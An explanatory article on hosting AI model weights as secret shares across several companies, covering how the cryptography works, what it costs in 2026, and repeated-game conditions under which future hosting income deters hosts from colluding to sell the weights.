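# When secret-shared model weights are safe with their hosts: leak payoffs, future hosting income and the end of the contract

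## What is secret-shared hosting, and why must the hosts not collude?

Secret-shared hosting is a way to run an AI model on other companies' computers without giving any one of them a copy. The developer, the company that trained the model, splits it into secret shares and pays several hosts to hold one share each and answer users' requests together. A single share reveals nothing about the model, but a large enough group of hosts can pool their shares, rebuild the model and sell it. Cryptography cannot stop them from doing this, but the prospect of losing future income from the developer might. Whether that is enough depends on factors such as the price a buyer would pay and how long the contract has left.

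### Weights and the companies that host them

Most of a language model is its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model is in use. The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model without paying the developer. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) points out that the structure of current language models is largely standard and often public, so the core of the intellectual property is in the weights.

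Developers have reasons to put weights on machines they don't control. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer models to customers through their own cloud platforms, a server near the user answers faster, and some customers want the model inside their own data centre. *SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) describes economic pressure on model owners to use less secure machines. But ordinary inference (running the model to get an answer) needs the weights in readable form, because the processor has to multiply by them. A host that runs a model this way can therefore copy it.

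### Splitting a weight into shares

With secret sharing, neither host holds a readable copy of the weights. In an invented example, the model has one weight, 37, and arithmetic wraps round at 101, so that 101 counts as 0 and 102 as 1. The developer draws a random number from 0 to 100, say 82, and gives it to host B. Host A gets 37 − 82 = −45, which wraps round to 56. Adding the two shares gives 56 + 82 = 138, which wraps round to 37, the original weight.

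Host A's 56 reveals nothing about the weight on its own. Each possible weight corresponds to exactly one value of B's share, and all those values are equally likely, so no amount of computing power would help A work out the weight. *SECO* (Chen and Khisti, 2024) defines additive sharing between two parties this way and extends it to any number of parties, all of whom must take part. A real system first converts fractional weights into large whole numbers, then repeats the split for every weight.

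A scheme that needs every host is brittle, since one outage stops the service. A threshold scheme relaxes this: with a threshold of k of n, any k of the n hosts can rebuild the weights and fewer than k learn nothing. Adi Shamir's method of 1979 does this for 2 of 3 by hiding the weight as the starting height of a straight line. The developer picks a random slope, say 44, and gives each host one point on the line 37 + 44x, again wrapping at 101:

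- Host 1 gets 37 + 44 = 81.
- Host 2 gets 37 + 88 = 125, which wraps to 24.
- Host 3 gets 37 + 132 = 169, which wraps to 68.

A single point fits 101 different lines, one for each possible weight, but two points determine the line. For example, hosts 1 and 2 compute 2 × 81 − 24 = 138, which is 37 modulo 101, and so recover the weight. The other two pairs use similar formulas. Higher thresholds use curves instead of a line.

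The extra resilience also gives a buyer more ways to obtain the weights. Under 2-of-2 sharing, both hosts must agree to a leak. Under 2-of-3, any of the three pairs of hosts could leak the weights, so if one host refuses, the buyer can still approach the other two.

### Computing without rebuilding the weights

The hosts also have to run the model, and they can do so while the weights stay in pieces. Suppose the model has to multiply the weight, 37, by an input of 5. Host A computes 56 × 5 = 280, which wraps to 78. Host B computes 82 × 5 = 410, which wraps to 6. The two results add up to 84, and 37 × 5 = 185 also wraps to 84, so the hosts get the correct product without either of them seeing the weight.

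In a real model, the numbers going into and out of each layer must also stay in shares, because hosts who could read them could recover the weights by algebra. Jain and colleagues show that an observer who collects enough inputs and outputs of one layer can write down linear equations and, in the worst case, solve them for the weights. Keeping these numbers in shares means the hosts have to multiply one shared number by another, which neither can do alone.

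The standard solution, which Donald Beaver published in 1991, uses up random numbers that somebody prepares in advance. A dealer (the developer could play this part) gives the hosts shares of two random numbers a and b and of their product c = ab. To multiply a weight w by an input x, the hosts reveal to each other d = w − a and e = x − b. Both look random, because a and b are. Then

wx = c + d·b + e·a + d·e

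and each host can work out its share of the right-hand side from what it holds. The random numbers are good for one multiplication only. Using them twice would leak a relation between the secrets.

Language models also contain steps that are neither additions nor multiplications, such as softmax, which turns scores into proportions. These steps need comparisons, which take many rounds of messages between the hosts when done on shares. A newer technique, function secret sharing, replaces much of that traffic with large single-use keys. Together, these methods are called secure multiparty computation.

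### What it costs in 2026

*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) audits 62 systems that run transformers, the architecture behind current language models, under cryptographic protection. The largest model run under conventional protection had 0.34 billion parameters in 2022, 7 billion in 2023 and 13 billion in 2024. The maximum has stayed at 13 billion since, while public models have passed a trillion. Larger models have been run only with concessions. One with 16.4 billion parameters uses only about 2.8 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), and for another with 70 billion, only part of the computation is encrypted.

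*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on two servers with one graphics processor each. One pass over 64 tokens took 10.6 seconds, against 12.5 seconds for Sigma, the best earlier system of the same kind. The FuseFSS pass also used up 160 gigabytes of single-use key material. This is real progress, but frontier hosting would need a far larger improvement.

This test makes the method look faster than it would be among rival hosts, for two reasons. First, Ma and colleagues treat the weights as public by default and hide only the user's prompt. They note that their technique also works with secret-shared weights, but multiplying by shared weights takes more work, so a system that hides the weights from its hosts should be slower. Second, rival companies keep their machines in different data centres, where the connection between them is slower. For BERT-large,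 a much smaller model, the time rises from a measured 3.0 seconds to a projected 23.4 seconds over a wide-area connection.

Das and colleagues extended the published costs of several designs to larger models. Per generated token, the figures for three of them are:

| Design | 7 to 13 billion parameters (published) | 70 billion (projected) | 405 billion (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parties and a dealer (Sigma), without the time to deliver keys | 23–38 s, 12–19 GB of traffic | 115 s, 58 GB | 384 s, 188 GB |
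| Three parties with secret shares (PUMA) | 164 s, 2.1 GB | 27 min, 21 GB | 2.6 h, 119 GB |
| Two parties, mixed with encryption (BumbleBee) | 832 s, 5.6 GB | 2.3 h, 18 GB | 13 h, 43 GB |

The rows rest on different assumptions, so they shouldn't be read as a ranking. Without cryptography, a 70-billion-parameter model produces a token in tens of milliseconds. At the first row's 115 seconds per token, a 500-token reply would take about 16 hours, and each pass would also need some 1.4 terabytes of fresh keys. These figures are extrapolations, but the method would be impractical even if they were two or three times too high.

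No frontier model is known to run on secret-shared weights. A company could be doing it quietly, though at these costs it is hard to see why it would. The economics of collusion therefore concern a design that engineers have shown only on small models, and its cost would have to fall a lot before anyone relied on it for a frontier model.

The alternative in use is trusted hardware. A processor seals off a region of memory that even the host's operating system cannot read, and signs a proof of which program runs inside. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer versions, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. The developer needs no second host, but relies on the chip and the company that operates it.

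### The assumption that the hosts do not collude

When any k of the n shares are enough to reconstruct the weights, the non-collusion assumption is that no k hosts ever combine their shares, directly or through a third party. *MORSE* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) assumes that neither of its two servers discloses anything to the other except what the protocol requires. The assumption has to hold over time because a copied share remains useful until the developer replaces the whole set (share refresh).

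Assuming that the hosts don't collude is different from assuming that they run the protocol correctly. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues audited, 55 assume "semi-honest" parties, who follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from it. Stronger designs check the hosts' results. *Silent Guardians* (Li and Zhang, 2026), for example, lets a client detect a server that returns a false result from a decision tree, a far simpler kind of model. But a host can sell a copy of its share and still return correct results, so such checks wouldn't detect the sale.

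Dauterman, Fang and colleagues (2022) observe that many academic works assume non-colluding servers exist, which leaves developers to work out how to get an independent company to run part of their system. Papers that do justify the assumption do so briefly. *P²RAG* (2026), on private document search, repeats Microsoft researchers' suggestion that collusion may be physically infeasible, too costly, illegal, or contrary to the parties' business interests. *SEDML* (2021) argues that established cloud companies have little reason to risk their reputations. *Cryptϵ* (2019) suggests that legal contracts or trusted hardware could enforce non-collusion. Li and Zhang name Amazon and Microsoft as a possible pair and call collusion between such independent providers unlikely in practice.

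*P²RAG* also cites two deployed products. Signal, the messaging service, spreads trust over hardware from different manufacturers. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, splits it between its own server and the user's device, and a user has no reason to help steal from their own wallet. Both are weaker precedents than they look, because neither involves rival companies that each hold a share of something a third party would pay for.

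Deng and colleagues develop the business argument most fully. If server A shows its share to server B, B has evidence of a leak and can invoke data privacy law against A and take A's customers. The same holds if B shows its share to A, so each keeps its share to itself out of commercial interest. *Pura* (2025), on face recognition, gives nearly the same reasoning for competing cloud providers.

As an account of hosts who hold valuable weights, this has gaps. B, with A's share in hand, can report A, or it can combine the two shares and sell the model. It reports only if A's customers are worth more to it than its part of the sale, and Deng and colleagues don't compare the two. If A and B swap shares at the same moment, each holds evidence against the other and a report exposes both. And the hosts need not show each other anything: each could send its share straight to the buyer, in which case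 no competitor ever receives the evidence. (Privacy law is also the wrong threat for model weights. A developer would more likely sue for breach of contract or theft of trade secrets.)

Rivalry does not guarantee that parties won't collude, either. *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (2017), which designs contracts to keep two cloud providers honest, notes that colluding parties are often competitors who cooperate for extra profit. *Mempool Privacy* (2023) lists cases from finance, including the manipulation of the Libor interest rate. It also warns that if members of a committee that jointly holds a decryption key decrypt early, it may be impossible to detect this or identify the culprits, and then neither fines nor reputation would deter them.

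So the usual justification is an informal economic claim, which may well be true for some hosts and some contracts. *When One Leak Pays Forever* (2026) treats the price of deterring collusion formally, which requires comparing a payment today with income spread over years.

### Present value, the discount factor and repeated games

A dollar next year is worth less than a dollar now, because a dollar now can earn a return in the meantime. If comparable safe investments pay 10% a year, about 91 cents today grows into a dollar in a year, so the present value of that dollar is about 91 cents. The discount factor, δ, is this conversion rate for one period, which in this example is 1/1.10, or about 0.91. A dollar two years away is worth δ², or about 83 cents, and so on.

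Now let a host earn a rent of m each year. Rent in this sense is its income from the contract after costs, minus what the same machines would earn elsewhere. If the rent arrives at the end of every year without end, its present value is

δm + δ²m + δ³m + … = δm/(1 − δ)

A host's continuation value is the discounted sum of the rents it expects if it stays honest. With an invented rent of $10 million a year and δ = 1/1.10, this is $100 million. If there is also a 5% chance each year that the contract ends before that year's payment, the host should count next year's dollar at 0.95/1.10, or about 0.86. This reduces the continuation value by more than a third, to $63 million.

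The last concept, the repeated game, comes from game theory, which studies choices whose results also depend on what others choose. In a one-shot game, the parties choose once and never meet again. A host would compare a leak payment of, say, $30 million with this year's $10 million in hosting income, and sell. In a repeated game, the parties face the same choice every period and can respond to what happened before. If the developer can find out which host leaked, it can end that host's contract, so the host now compares $30 million with a stream of hosting income worth $63 million.

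Repetition helps the developer, but hosts that deal with each other year after year can also learn to trust each other, which makes a joint leak easier to arrange. A leak also differs from the textbook case of two firms that start a price war and later make peace, because the developer can punish the hosts afterwards but cannot make the weights secret again.

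## When does future hosting income outweigh the gain from one leak?

Comparing a $30 million leak payment with $63 million of future hosting income assumes that the developer always finds out who leaked. It might not, and the host would then keep both the payment and the contract, so the condition for honest hosting has to include that chance. No published model fits this contract exactly, so the formulas and dollar figures below are new and derived from standard repeated-game reasoning, unless an author is named.

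### One host's choice

Suppose the contract has no end date and gives each host a rent of m per period. A buyer offers P for the weights. Rebuilding them takes k hosts, who each get L = P/k if they split the money equally. With probability q, the developer traces a leak to the hosts responsible. Each of those hosts then loses its contract and pays a fine F, which may be zero.

The host earns the current period's rent whether or not it leaks, because the developer needs time to investigate. A leak can therefore lose the host only later rents, so the continuation value is still W = δm/(1 − δ).

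An honest host has W. A host that leaks gets L straight away. With probability 1 − q it also keeps W, and with probability q it loses W and pays F. On average, leaking is therefore worth

L + (1 − q)W − qF

Honesty is at least as good when W is no smaller than this. Subtracting (1 − q)W from both sides and moving the fine across gives q(W + F) ≥ L, or in full

q(δm/(1 − δ) + F) ≥ L

The left side is the host's expected loss from leaking, and the right side is its gain.

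A host could also refuse today and leak later. In an open-ended contract whose terms never change, waiting gains it nothing. Next period's comparison is the same as today's, so if refusing is right now, it will be right then. And if leaking pays at all, it pays most now, because a delayed gain is worth less. (This stops being true once the contract has an end date or the model starts to lose value.)

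With no fine, the condition becomes qδm ≥ L(1 − δ), which rearranges to

δ ≥ L/(L + qm)

The right side is the critical discount factor. A host whose own discount factor is lower should leak.

The condition is easier to read as an interest rate. If r is the host's discount rate per period, so that δ = 1/(1 + r), then W = m/r and the host stays honest as long as r ≤ qm/L. Leaking is like taking out a loan that the host never finishes repaying, since it receives L today and gives up qm, on average, in every later period. The interest rate on this loan is qm/L, so leaking is attractive only to a host whose discount rate is higher than that.

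### A worked example

In this invented example, any two of three hosts can rebuild the weights. Each host earns a rent of $20 million a quarter and discounts the future at 12% a year, so its quarterly discount factor δ is about 0.972. A buyer offers $300 million, which two leaking hosts would split equally. The developer traces a leak half the time, and there is no fine.

Each host's future rents are worth about $696 million. A host that leaks gains $150 million but has an expected loss of half its future rents, or $348 million, so the hosts stay honest. The critical discount factor is 150/(150 + 0.5 × 20) = 0.9375, which corresponds to a discount rate of 6.7% a quarter, or about 29% a year.

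Changing one number at a time shows how much room there is:

| Quantity | In the example | The host leaks if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Leak price | $300 million | above $696 million |
| Rent per host per quarter | $20 million | below $8.6 million |
| Attribution probability | 0.5 | below 0.22 |
| Discount rate per year | 12% | above 29% |
| Chance each quarter that the contract ends for unrelated reasons | 0 | above 3.6% |

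The last row is the most worrying. A 3.6% chance per quarter is roughly a one-in-seven chance per year that the developer changes suppliers, goes out of business or drops secret-shared hosting. That risk doesn't seem unusual for a technology contract, and it alone would eliminate the margin. The example's 12% accounts only for the delay in receiving money, so "open-ended" here means a contract that the host expects to continue.

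The rent m, the chance of attribution q and the leak price L affect the condition only through the ratio qm/L. Halving the rent makes the condition harder to meet by the same amount as halving the chance of attribution or doubling the leak price. The leak price depends largely on how long the buyer can use the weights, and the chance of attribution depends on how the developer investigates, but the condition treats both as given.

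The condition also implies that this kind of deterrence is expensive. With no fine, each host needs a continuation value of at least L/q, here $300 million. The developer cannot know which two hosts a buyer will approach, so it must provide this to all three. Protecting against a $300 million offer therefore takes $900 million in above-market pay, measured in present value. In general, the total is n/(kq) times the leak price. Certain attribution alone would halve it to $450 million, and requiring all three hosts' shares to rebuild the weights would alone reduce it to $600 million.

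A fine costs the developer much less than continuation value does. Each dollar of fine replaces a dollar of continuation value in the no-leak condition, and an honest host never pays it. But the developer has to prove that the host leaked the weights, and the host has to have enough money to pay.

### When the leakers can pay one another

Real hosts will differ. Suppose the developer still pays $60 million in rent a quarter, but one host earns $44 million of it, another $12 million and the smallest $4 million. With the other numbers unchanged, their expected losses from leaking are about $766 million, $209 million and $70 million.

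If leakers must split $300 million equally, nobody leaks. The smallest host would accept $150 million, but it needs a partner, and both possible partners would lose more than they gained. If the smallest host can give $65 million of its half to the middle one, both come out ahead, because together they gain $300 million and expect to lose $278 million. The middle host receives $215 million against an expected loss of $209 million, and the smallest keeps $85 million against an expected loss of $70 million.

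So when leakers can pay one another, a developer has to look at the group's total. Every possible group of k hosts must satisfy

sum of q(W + F) over the group's members ≥ P

Checking the k hosts with the smallest expected losses is enough, because any other group of k would lose at least as much. A group's expected loss is the sum of its members' expected losses, whether the developer tends to catch leakers together or one at a time.

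This group condition is stricter than requiring that at least one host refuse an equal split. If the k hosts with the smallest losses would together lose at least P, then at least one of them would lose P/k or more and refuse an equal split. But one host may refuse an equal split even when the group's combined losses are less than P, as in the example with three unequal hosts. For identical hosts the two conditions are the same, so the first example used only one.

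The buyer can replace transfers between the leaking hosts by paying one host $215 million and the other $85 million directly. A host can't sue its partner for breaking an illegal promise, but with direct payments the hosts don't have to trust each other or even know each other's price. A developer should therefore plan around the group condition.

It also favours dividing the rent evenly. With $20 million for each host, a buyer has to offer more than $696 million. With the same total divided unevenly, $278 million is enough. If the developer spends M per period on rents and divides it equally among n hosts, the leak price that it can withstand is

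q × (k/n) × M/r

With M at $60 million a quarter, this comes to $696 million for 2 of 3 hosts, about $1.04 billion for 3 of 3, and $418 million for 2 of 5. Adding hosts without raising the threshold weakens the deterrent because each host earns less.

### A price for collusion among data-centre companies

The closest published analysis of a threshold group with unequal members is a blockchain paper, *TEEBFT* (Shamis, Stephenson and Zhou, 2025), which examines when the companies that operate trusted hardware would break into it together. It assumes that anyone with physical access to a machine can extract its secrets, so the protection has to come from what the companies stand to lose. An attack needs at least K of the n companies, and those that take part split the prize equally. The sanction for getting caught includes fines, lost customers and a lower share price, and its size differs by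 company.

Shamis and colleagues prove that if any group of K companies would profit from colluding, the K companies with the smallest sanctions would too, since replacing a member with one that has less to lose never makes the plan worse. Whether that group colludes depends on its member with the largest sanction, because an equal share of the prize has to make up for that member's risk. Applied to the three unequal hosts, this rule would exclude a leak because the $12 million host would refuse an equal share. But a leak becomes possible if the smallest host or the buyer pays that host extra, which the rule doesn't account for.

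In the notation used here, with p for the chance that the developer catches the group and F for the decisive member's sanction, their model rules out collusion when

pF > (1 − p)L

The factor 1 − p assumes that a group that gets caught also loses the prize. This makes sense for secrets that thieves have to exploit over time. But a host that sells weights gets paid on delivery and may well keep the money even if caught, in which case the right side should be L. The condition would then be too lenient for weights, by a factor of two at p = 0.5, unless a court could recover the payment.

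Refusing to collude is always a stable outcome in their model, because a company that expects the others to refuse gains nothing by looking for partners and might get caught asking. Colluding is also stable when it is profitable. Shamis and colleagues argue that if each company has slightly different private information, the companies will collude whenever it is profitable. This looks too strong, because a company unsure of its partners should want some extra profit to cover the risk of a failed attempt. But companies that can talk to each other don't have to guess what the others will do, and in any case a developer is wise to assume that they will collude whenever it is profitable.

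The analysis also covers larger numbers of companies, assuming that the second-largest company has half as much to lose as the largest, the third a third as much, and so on. With an odd number of companies and a majority threshold, a bigger system needs a bigger colluding group, which has to include companies with less to lose. Each member also gets a smaller share of the gain from the leak. These two effects cancel exactly, but each additional member adds another chance of getting caught, so larger majorities do help deter leaks.

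Their headline estimate is that three of five providers could safely guard about $1.19 trillion. It rests on three numbers:

- A sanction of $135 billion, which is 7.5% of a market value of $1.8 trillion. The percentage comes from average falls in share price after security breaches.
- A 15% chance of detection, based on a 1991 study that put a price-fixing cartel's risk of getting caught at 13% to 17% a year.
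- An assumption that colluders could extract only 6% of the guarded value before others reacted.

The last assumption fails for model weights. Someone who reads secret trading orders needs long-term access to profit from them, but a buyer gets all the weights at once. The relevant figure is therefore the prize itself, 6% of $1.19 trillion, or about $71 billion. The sanction is also too large by the model's own logic, because $135 billion is what a company at the top of the market would lose, and the decisive member is only the third-largest of five. If that member has a third as much to lose, the prize that the system can withstand falls to $24 billion, or to about $19 billion if colluders can pay one another.

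Even $19 billion is far above the $300 million in the running example, and nearly all of the difference comes from the assumed fall in share price. If hosts in the example stood to lose only their rents, a 15% chance of attribution would give each an expected loss of $104 million against a gain of $150 million, and they would leak. But if an attributed leak also cost a host $1.35 billion in reputation, a hundredth of the estimate by Shamis and colleagues, its expected loss would rise to about $307 million and it would not leak.

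For a giant cloud company, then, the contract may matter less than the rest of its business. A breach that takes 7.5% off an ordinary firm's value probably takes a smaller fraction off such a large company's, but the conclusion holds even if the 7.5% figure is much too high. The conclusion is much weaker for a small company that rents out chips, which has less reputation to lose and which a buyer would therefore approach first.

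### Paying above the going rate

The idea of paying extra to secure good conduct is much older than computing. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) quotes Adam Smith's observation that goldsmiths and jewellers earned more than other workers of equal or greater skill because they were entrusted with precious metals. A contractor who holds a secret share of a frontier model is similarly entrusted with something valuable.

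Gary Becker and George Stigler's *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers* (1974) proposes keeping public officials honest by monitoring them and paying them more. An official who takes a bribe of a given size is caught with a given probability, and the government sets wages high enough that the official can expect to lose more than the bribe is worth. A host faces the same choice, with the leak payment in place of the bribe and q as the probability of getting caught.

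Becker and Stigler point out that a government paying high wages can recover the cost by charging an entrance fee for the job. A developer could likewise charge hosts for the contract. In the running example, a host could pay up to $696 million at the start and still break even by staying honest. The host can't recover the fee by leaking, so it has as much to lose from a leak as it would without the fee. But it has to trust the developer not to take the fee and then end the contract on a false accusation.

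Klein and Leffler study firms that promise high quality to customers who can't check it before they buy. They assume that no court enforces the promise, that managers care only about wealth, and that all customers learn at once when a firm cheats. Firms still cheat at the competitive price, because a firm that earns nothing extra on future sales loses nothing when those sales disappear. Firms keep their promises only if the price sufficiently exceeds the costs they could recover elsewhere.

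Developers usually buy hosting by making suppliers compete until the price is as low as possible, but this weakens the hosts' incentive to protect the weights. If competition brings the rent down to zero, the condition for honesty shrinks to qF ≥ L, and only the fine deters a leak.

Equipment costs tie a host to the contract only if the host can't recover them elsewhere. General-purpose chips don't, however expensive they are, because the host can lease them to somebody else. But if the host has bought equipment that works only with this developer's protocol, the income that covers its cost counts as economic rent, since the equipment would earn nothing elsewhere. A host can therefore have a lot to lose even if its return over the whole contract is ordinary.

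Some rent is always high enough to deter a leak, because the payment for a leak doesn't depend on the host's rent, although the developer may not be able to afford that rent. Poor quality is harder to deter with a higher price, which raises both the future income a firm loses by cheating and what it earns on each bad product. Klein and Leffler therefore need an extra condition to be sure that some price will work. At 5% interest, for example, it is enough that a cheating firm doesn't expand its output by more than 20 times what it would sell honestly.

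Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz applied the same logic to employment in 1984. An employer that can't watch everyone pays more than the market wage so that workers fear dismissal. But workers fear dismissal only if an equally good job is hard to find, and in their model it is hard to find because of unemployment.

A host's equivalent of an equally good job is a contract with another developer. Suppose a traced host in the running example can find a replacement contract on the same terms after one year. It loses four quarters of rent, worth about $75 million, and its expected loss falls from $348 million to $37 million, so it would leak. The exclusion would have to last 20 quarters, or five years, to deter it. The $696 million therefore deters a leak only if other developers learn about the leak and refuse to hire the host.

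### Rational secret sharing: the opposite problem

Since 2004, cryptographers have studied self-interested holders of secret shares, usually to get them to reveal their shares so that everyone can learn the secret. A developer has the opposite aim, because it wants its hosts never to reveal their shares.

*Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation* (Halpern and Teague, 2004) assumes that each party mainly wants to learn the secret and, secondarily, wants as few others as possible to learn it. If all parties broadcast their shares at the same moment, sending a share never helps the sender. A party that stays silent learns the secret alone if exactly enough others send their shares, and is no worse off in every other case. Rational parties therefore send nothing, and no one learns the secret.

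Adding more rounds doesn't solve this if everyone knows a limit on how many there will be. Nobody has a reason to send a share in the last possible round, so nobody can expect to be rewarded then for sending one in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Halpern and Teague avoid this by keeping the parties from knowing which round will be the last. In a simplified version of their protocol, three parties need all three shares to recover the secret, and each tosses a coin in every round. Those who get heads are supposed to send their shares, and afterwards everyone reveals their coin. If someone with heads didn't send a share, the others stop for good. Otherwise a trusted issuer hands out new shares and they try again.

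A party with heads that stays silent learns the secret alone only if the other two also tossed heads, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise, the others catch it and it learns nothing. If learning nothing is worth zero, cheating is worthwhile only when exclusive knowledge is worth more than four times as much as shared knowledge, and a lower chance of heads can deter cheating even then. The full protocol needs a further step so that no party learns the secret alone by luck. A developer offers a host the same kind of bargain, in which a leak brings a possible gain now and a probable loss of future income.

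Repeating the game offers a simpler solution. Maleka, Shareef and Pandu Rangan (2008), in *Rational Secret Sharing with Repeated Games*, were the first to have the same parties reconstruct one secret after another, which makes a protocol without random coins possible. *Repeated rational secret sharing, revisited* (2014) adds four punishment strategies that sustain cooperation when the game repeats forever. It also confirms that cooperation collapses when the number of games is finite and the parties know everything about one another, a result relevant to hosting contracts with a fixed end.

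The result for endless repetition carries over to hosts almost unchanged. Let each party gain U from a secret that everyone learns and U⁺ from a secret that it alone learns, and suppose a single defection ends cooperation for ever. Cooperating is worth U/(1 − δ) in total and defecting is worth U⁺, so cooperation lasts if

δ ≥ (U⁺ − U)/U⁺

If we replace U with the rent m, and the extra gain U⁺ − U with the leak payment L, the right side becomes L/(L + m), the critical discount factor derived earlier with q = 1. The mathematics is the same whether good conduct means sending a share or keeping it.

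If a party fails to send its share, the others notice immediately, so the probability of detection, q, is 1. The sale of a copied share may leave no such sign, so q can be lower. The rent needed to deter a leak grows in proportion to 1/q. Results that assume visible defection therefore overstate how safe the weights are.

The punishments also need changing. *Socio-Rational Secret Sharing as a New Direction in Rational Cryptography*, by Nojoumian and Stinson, describes two that Maleka and colleagues considered. In the first, all parties withhold their shares forever after the first defection, which also hurts those who did not defect. In the second, they withhold shares only from the defector, and only for a fixed number of games. Nojoumian and Stinson object that a party could then defect over a valuable secret and sit out several games with less valuable ones. A host could do the same if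 a developer gives it shares of small models first and then a share of a frontier model, since its hosting income may still reflect the smaller models.

They propose giving each party a public reputation that affects how often it is invited to later games. They prove that cooperation is then the better choice whatever the others do, but the proof assumes that parties care much more about their reputation than about today's secret. For hosts, this would mean assuming that W is much larger than L, when a developer needs to find out whether it is. The scheme also reserves some places, perhaps 20%, for parties with bad reputations so that they can redeem themselves. This is reasonable when a defection spoils one auction, but a developer that rehired leakers would reduce the loss meant to deter them.

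Another option is to punish everyone under suspicion. In *A Game Theory based Repeated Rational Secret Sharing Scheme*, Nanavati and Jinwala penalize the whole group if more than one party defaults, on the assumption that they may have colluded. A developer could similarly dismiss all three hosts after a leak it couldn't trace, so leakers would lose their contracts whenever the developer learned of the leak. But an honest host would lose its contract too, so a host that expected the other two to leak would have little reason to refuse.

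The original dilemma gives the developer some protection against hosts that want the weights for themselves. Each host would like to receive the other's share without sending its own. If host 1 sends first, host 2 can rebuild the model and send nothing back. Halpern and Teague prove that no mechanism of the kind they consider solves this problem for two parties that need both shares, even without a time limit. Two hosts could reduce the risk by swapping a small part of the model at a time, but the host that sent the last part would still have to trust the other.

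The obstacles described in the results about rational secret sharing make a swap between rival hosts harder, but offer little protection against a sale to an outside buyer. A host that wants money has no reason to care whether the other host also learns the weights, and the buyer can deposit the payment with a third party until both shares arrive.

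## What is a leak worth when the buyer can keep using the weights?

The buyer in the running example offers $300 million, a figure we have not yet explained. A real buyer's offer would depend on how much the weights earn or save it in each period (the use value, v) and on how long they stay useful. One leak can pay off for years, so a penalty large enough to deter the theft of one quarter's profits may still be far too small.

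### One leak, many rounds

The closest formal treatment is *When One Leak Pays Forever*, which Tingyi Lin, Shawn Yu and two colleagues published in September 2026. Their main case is a blockchain whose users encrypt pending transactions so that traders can't see a large order and buy ahead of it. A committee holds the decryption key in shares and decrypts each batch only after fixing the order of its transactions. Enough members acting together could decrypt early and sell access to a trader. If the same key is used for many batches, one sale exposes all of them.

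Their model has five ingredients:

- Time runs in rounds, and δ is the discount factor per round.
- A coalition S is any group with enough shares to decrypt. Its members can pay one another, so it acts as a single player.
- The stage value v_t(S) is what the coalition can earn from a buyer's early access to round t.
- The reachability set R_S(t) contains every round that the buyer can read after a leak in round t. It always includes t itself.
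- The exposure κ(S) is the one-time loss that the coalition suffers for leaking, such as a forfeited deposit, a legal penalty or lost rewards.

They also assume that a leak is public and ends the coalition's part in the protocol, so each coalition leaks at most once. A leak in round t is then worth the discounted value of all the rounds it opens:

Λ_t(S) = sum of δ^(r−t) × v_r(S) over every round r in R_S(t)

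The main theorem is that a coalition stays honest exactly when κ(S) is at least Λ_t(S) for every round t. Because the leak is the coalition's last act, any plan is worth Λ_t(S) − κ(S) at the moment of the leak. If this value is never positive, no plan gains anything, but if it is positive in some round, the coalition can gain by behaving honestly until then and leaking.

When every round is worth the same amount v, the penalty that a developer needs depends only on how long the leaked key works:

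- For a key that works in one round, it is v.
- For a key that works in w rounds, it is v(1 − δ^w)/(1 − δ), which is never more than wv.
- For a key that never expires, it is v/(1 − δ).

The last expression grows without limit as δ approaches 1. The penalty has to cover 20 rounds' worth of value at δ = 0.95 and 100 rounds' worth at δ = 0.99. A coalition pays a fixed penalty once but collects the gain every round, so the more it cares about later rounds, the larger the penalty must be.

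Lin and colleagues illustrate this with invented figures of $50,000 a round and δ = 0.95. A key that never expires requires a penalty of $1,000,000, one that works for four rounds requires about $185,494, and one that works for a single round requires $50,000. If investigators identify the leakers with probability 0.4 and fine them $500,000, the expected penalty is $200,000. That is more than enough for a one-round key and barely enough for a four-round key, but only a fifth of what a permanent key requires.

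The theorem is exact, but its inputs come from outside the model, and Lin and colleagues leave open how to derive one of them, the stage value, from the behaviour of competing buyers. They use data on 196,691 recorded attacks of this kind on the Ethereum blockchain, in which the median profit was $24 and the largest was $20,084. For a key that serves 32 blocks, the required penalty ranges from about $770 if each block is worth the median to about $643,000 if each is worth the maximum.

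### Why rebuilt weights are worse than a leaked key

A system that uses decryption keys can switch to a new key every round so that a buyer of the old key learns nothing more, but weights have no equivalent protection. Share refresh stops a buyer from combining an old share with a new one, but a buyer that has already rebuilt the model doesn't need shares. In the theorem's terms, the reachability set for weights is every period until the model is obsolete.

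Encrypted transactions also become public soon, so early access to any one batch is valuable only briefly. The developer plans never to publish the weights, so no planned release will end the advantage of having a stolen copy.

Lin and colleagues propose two ways to limit the required penalty when a leaked capability lasts a long time. One is to shorten the capability's life, which a developer can't do once somebody else has the weights. The other is to make the penalty grow with use, for instance by charging the leakers for every round in which the buyer can exploit the capability. A court is unlikely to collect such a charge from a host every quarter, but losing a hosting contract has much the same effect, because the host forgoes its rent in every later period.

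### Why patience mostly cancels out

The following result is a new derivation, which combines the value of a permanent leak with the hosts' condition for honesty. Suppose the weights are worth v per period to the buyer from the moment of the leak and never lose value. The buyer and the hosts use the same discount factor, the rents would also continue for ever, and there is no fine. The buyer would then pay up to P = v/(1 − δ). A group of k identical hosts expects to lose qk × δm/(1 − δ), so it stays honest if

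qk × δm/(1 − δ) ≥ v/(1 − δ)

Both sides contain 1/(1 − δ). Cancelling it leaves

qkmδ ≥ v

The rent the group expects to lose each period must be at least what the buyer gains each period. The remaining δ is there because the buyer starts using the weights immediately, whereas the hosts lose their rent only from the next period. If the buyer needs one period to get the model running, this δ disappears too.

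In the running example, two hosts each earn $20 million a quarter and the developer traces a leak half the time, so qkm is $20 million. At a discount rate of 12% a year, the hosts refuse any buyer whose use value is below $19.4 million a quarter. The limit is $19.8 million at 5% and $18.7 million at 30%, so raising the rate sixfold lowers the limit by about 5%.

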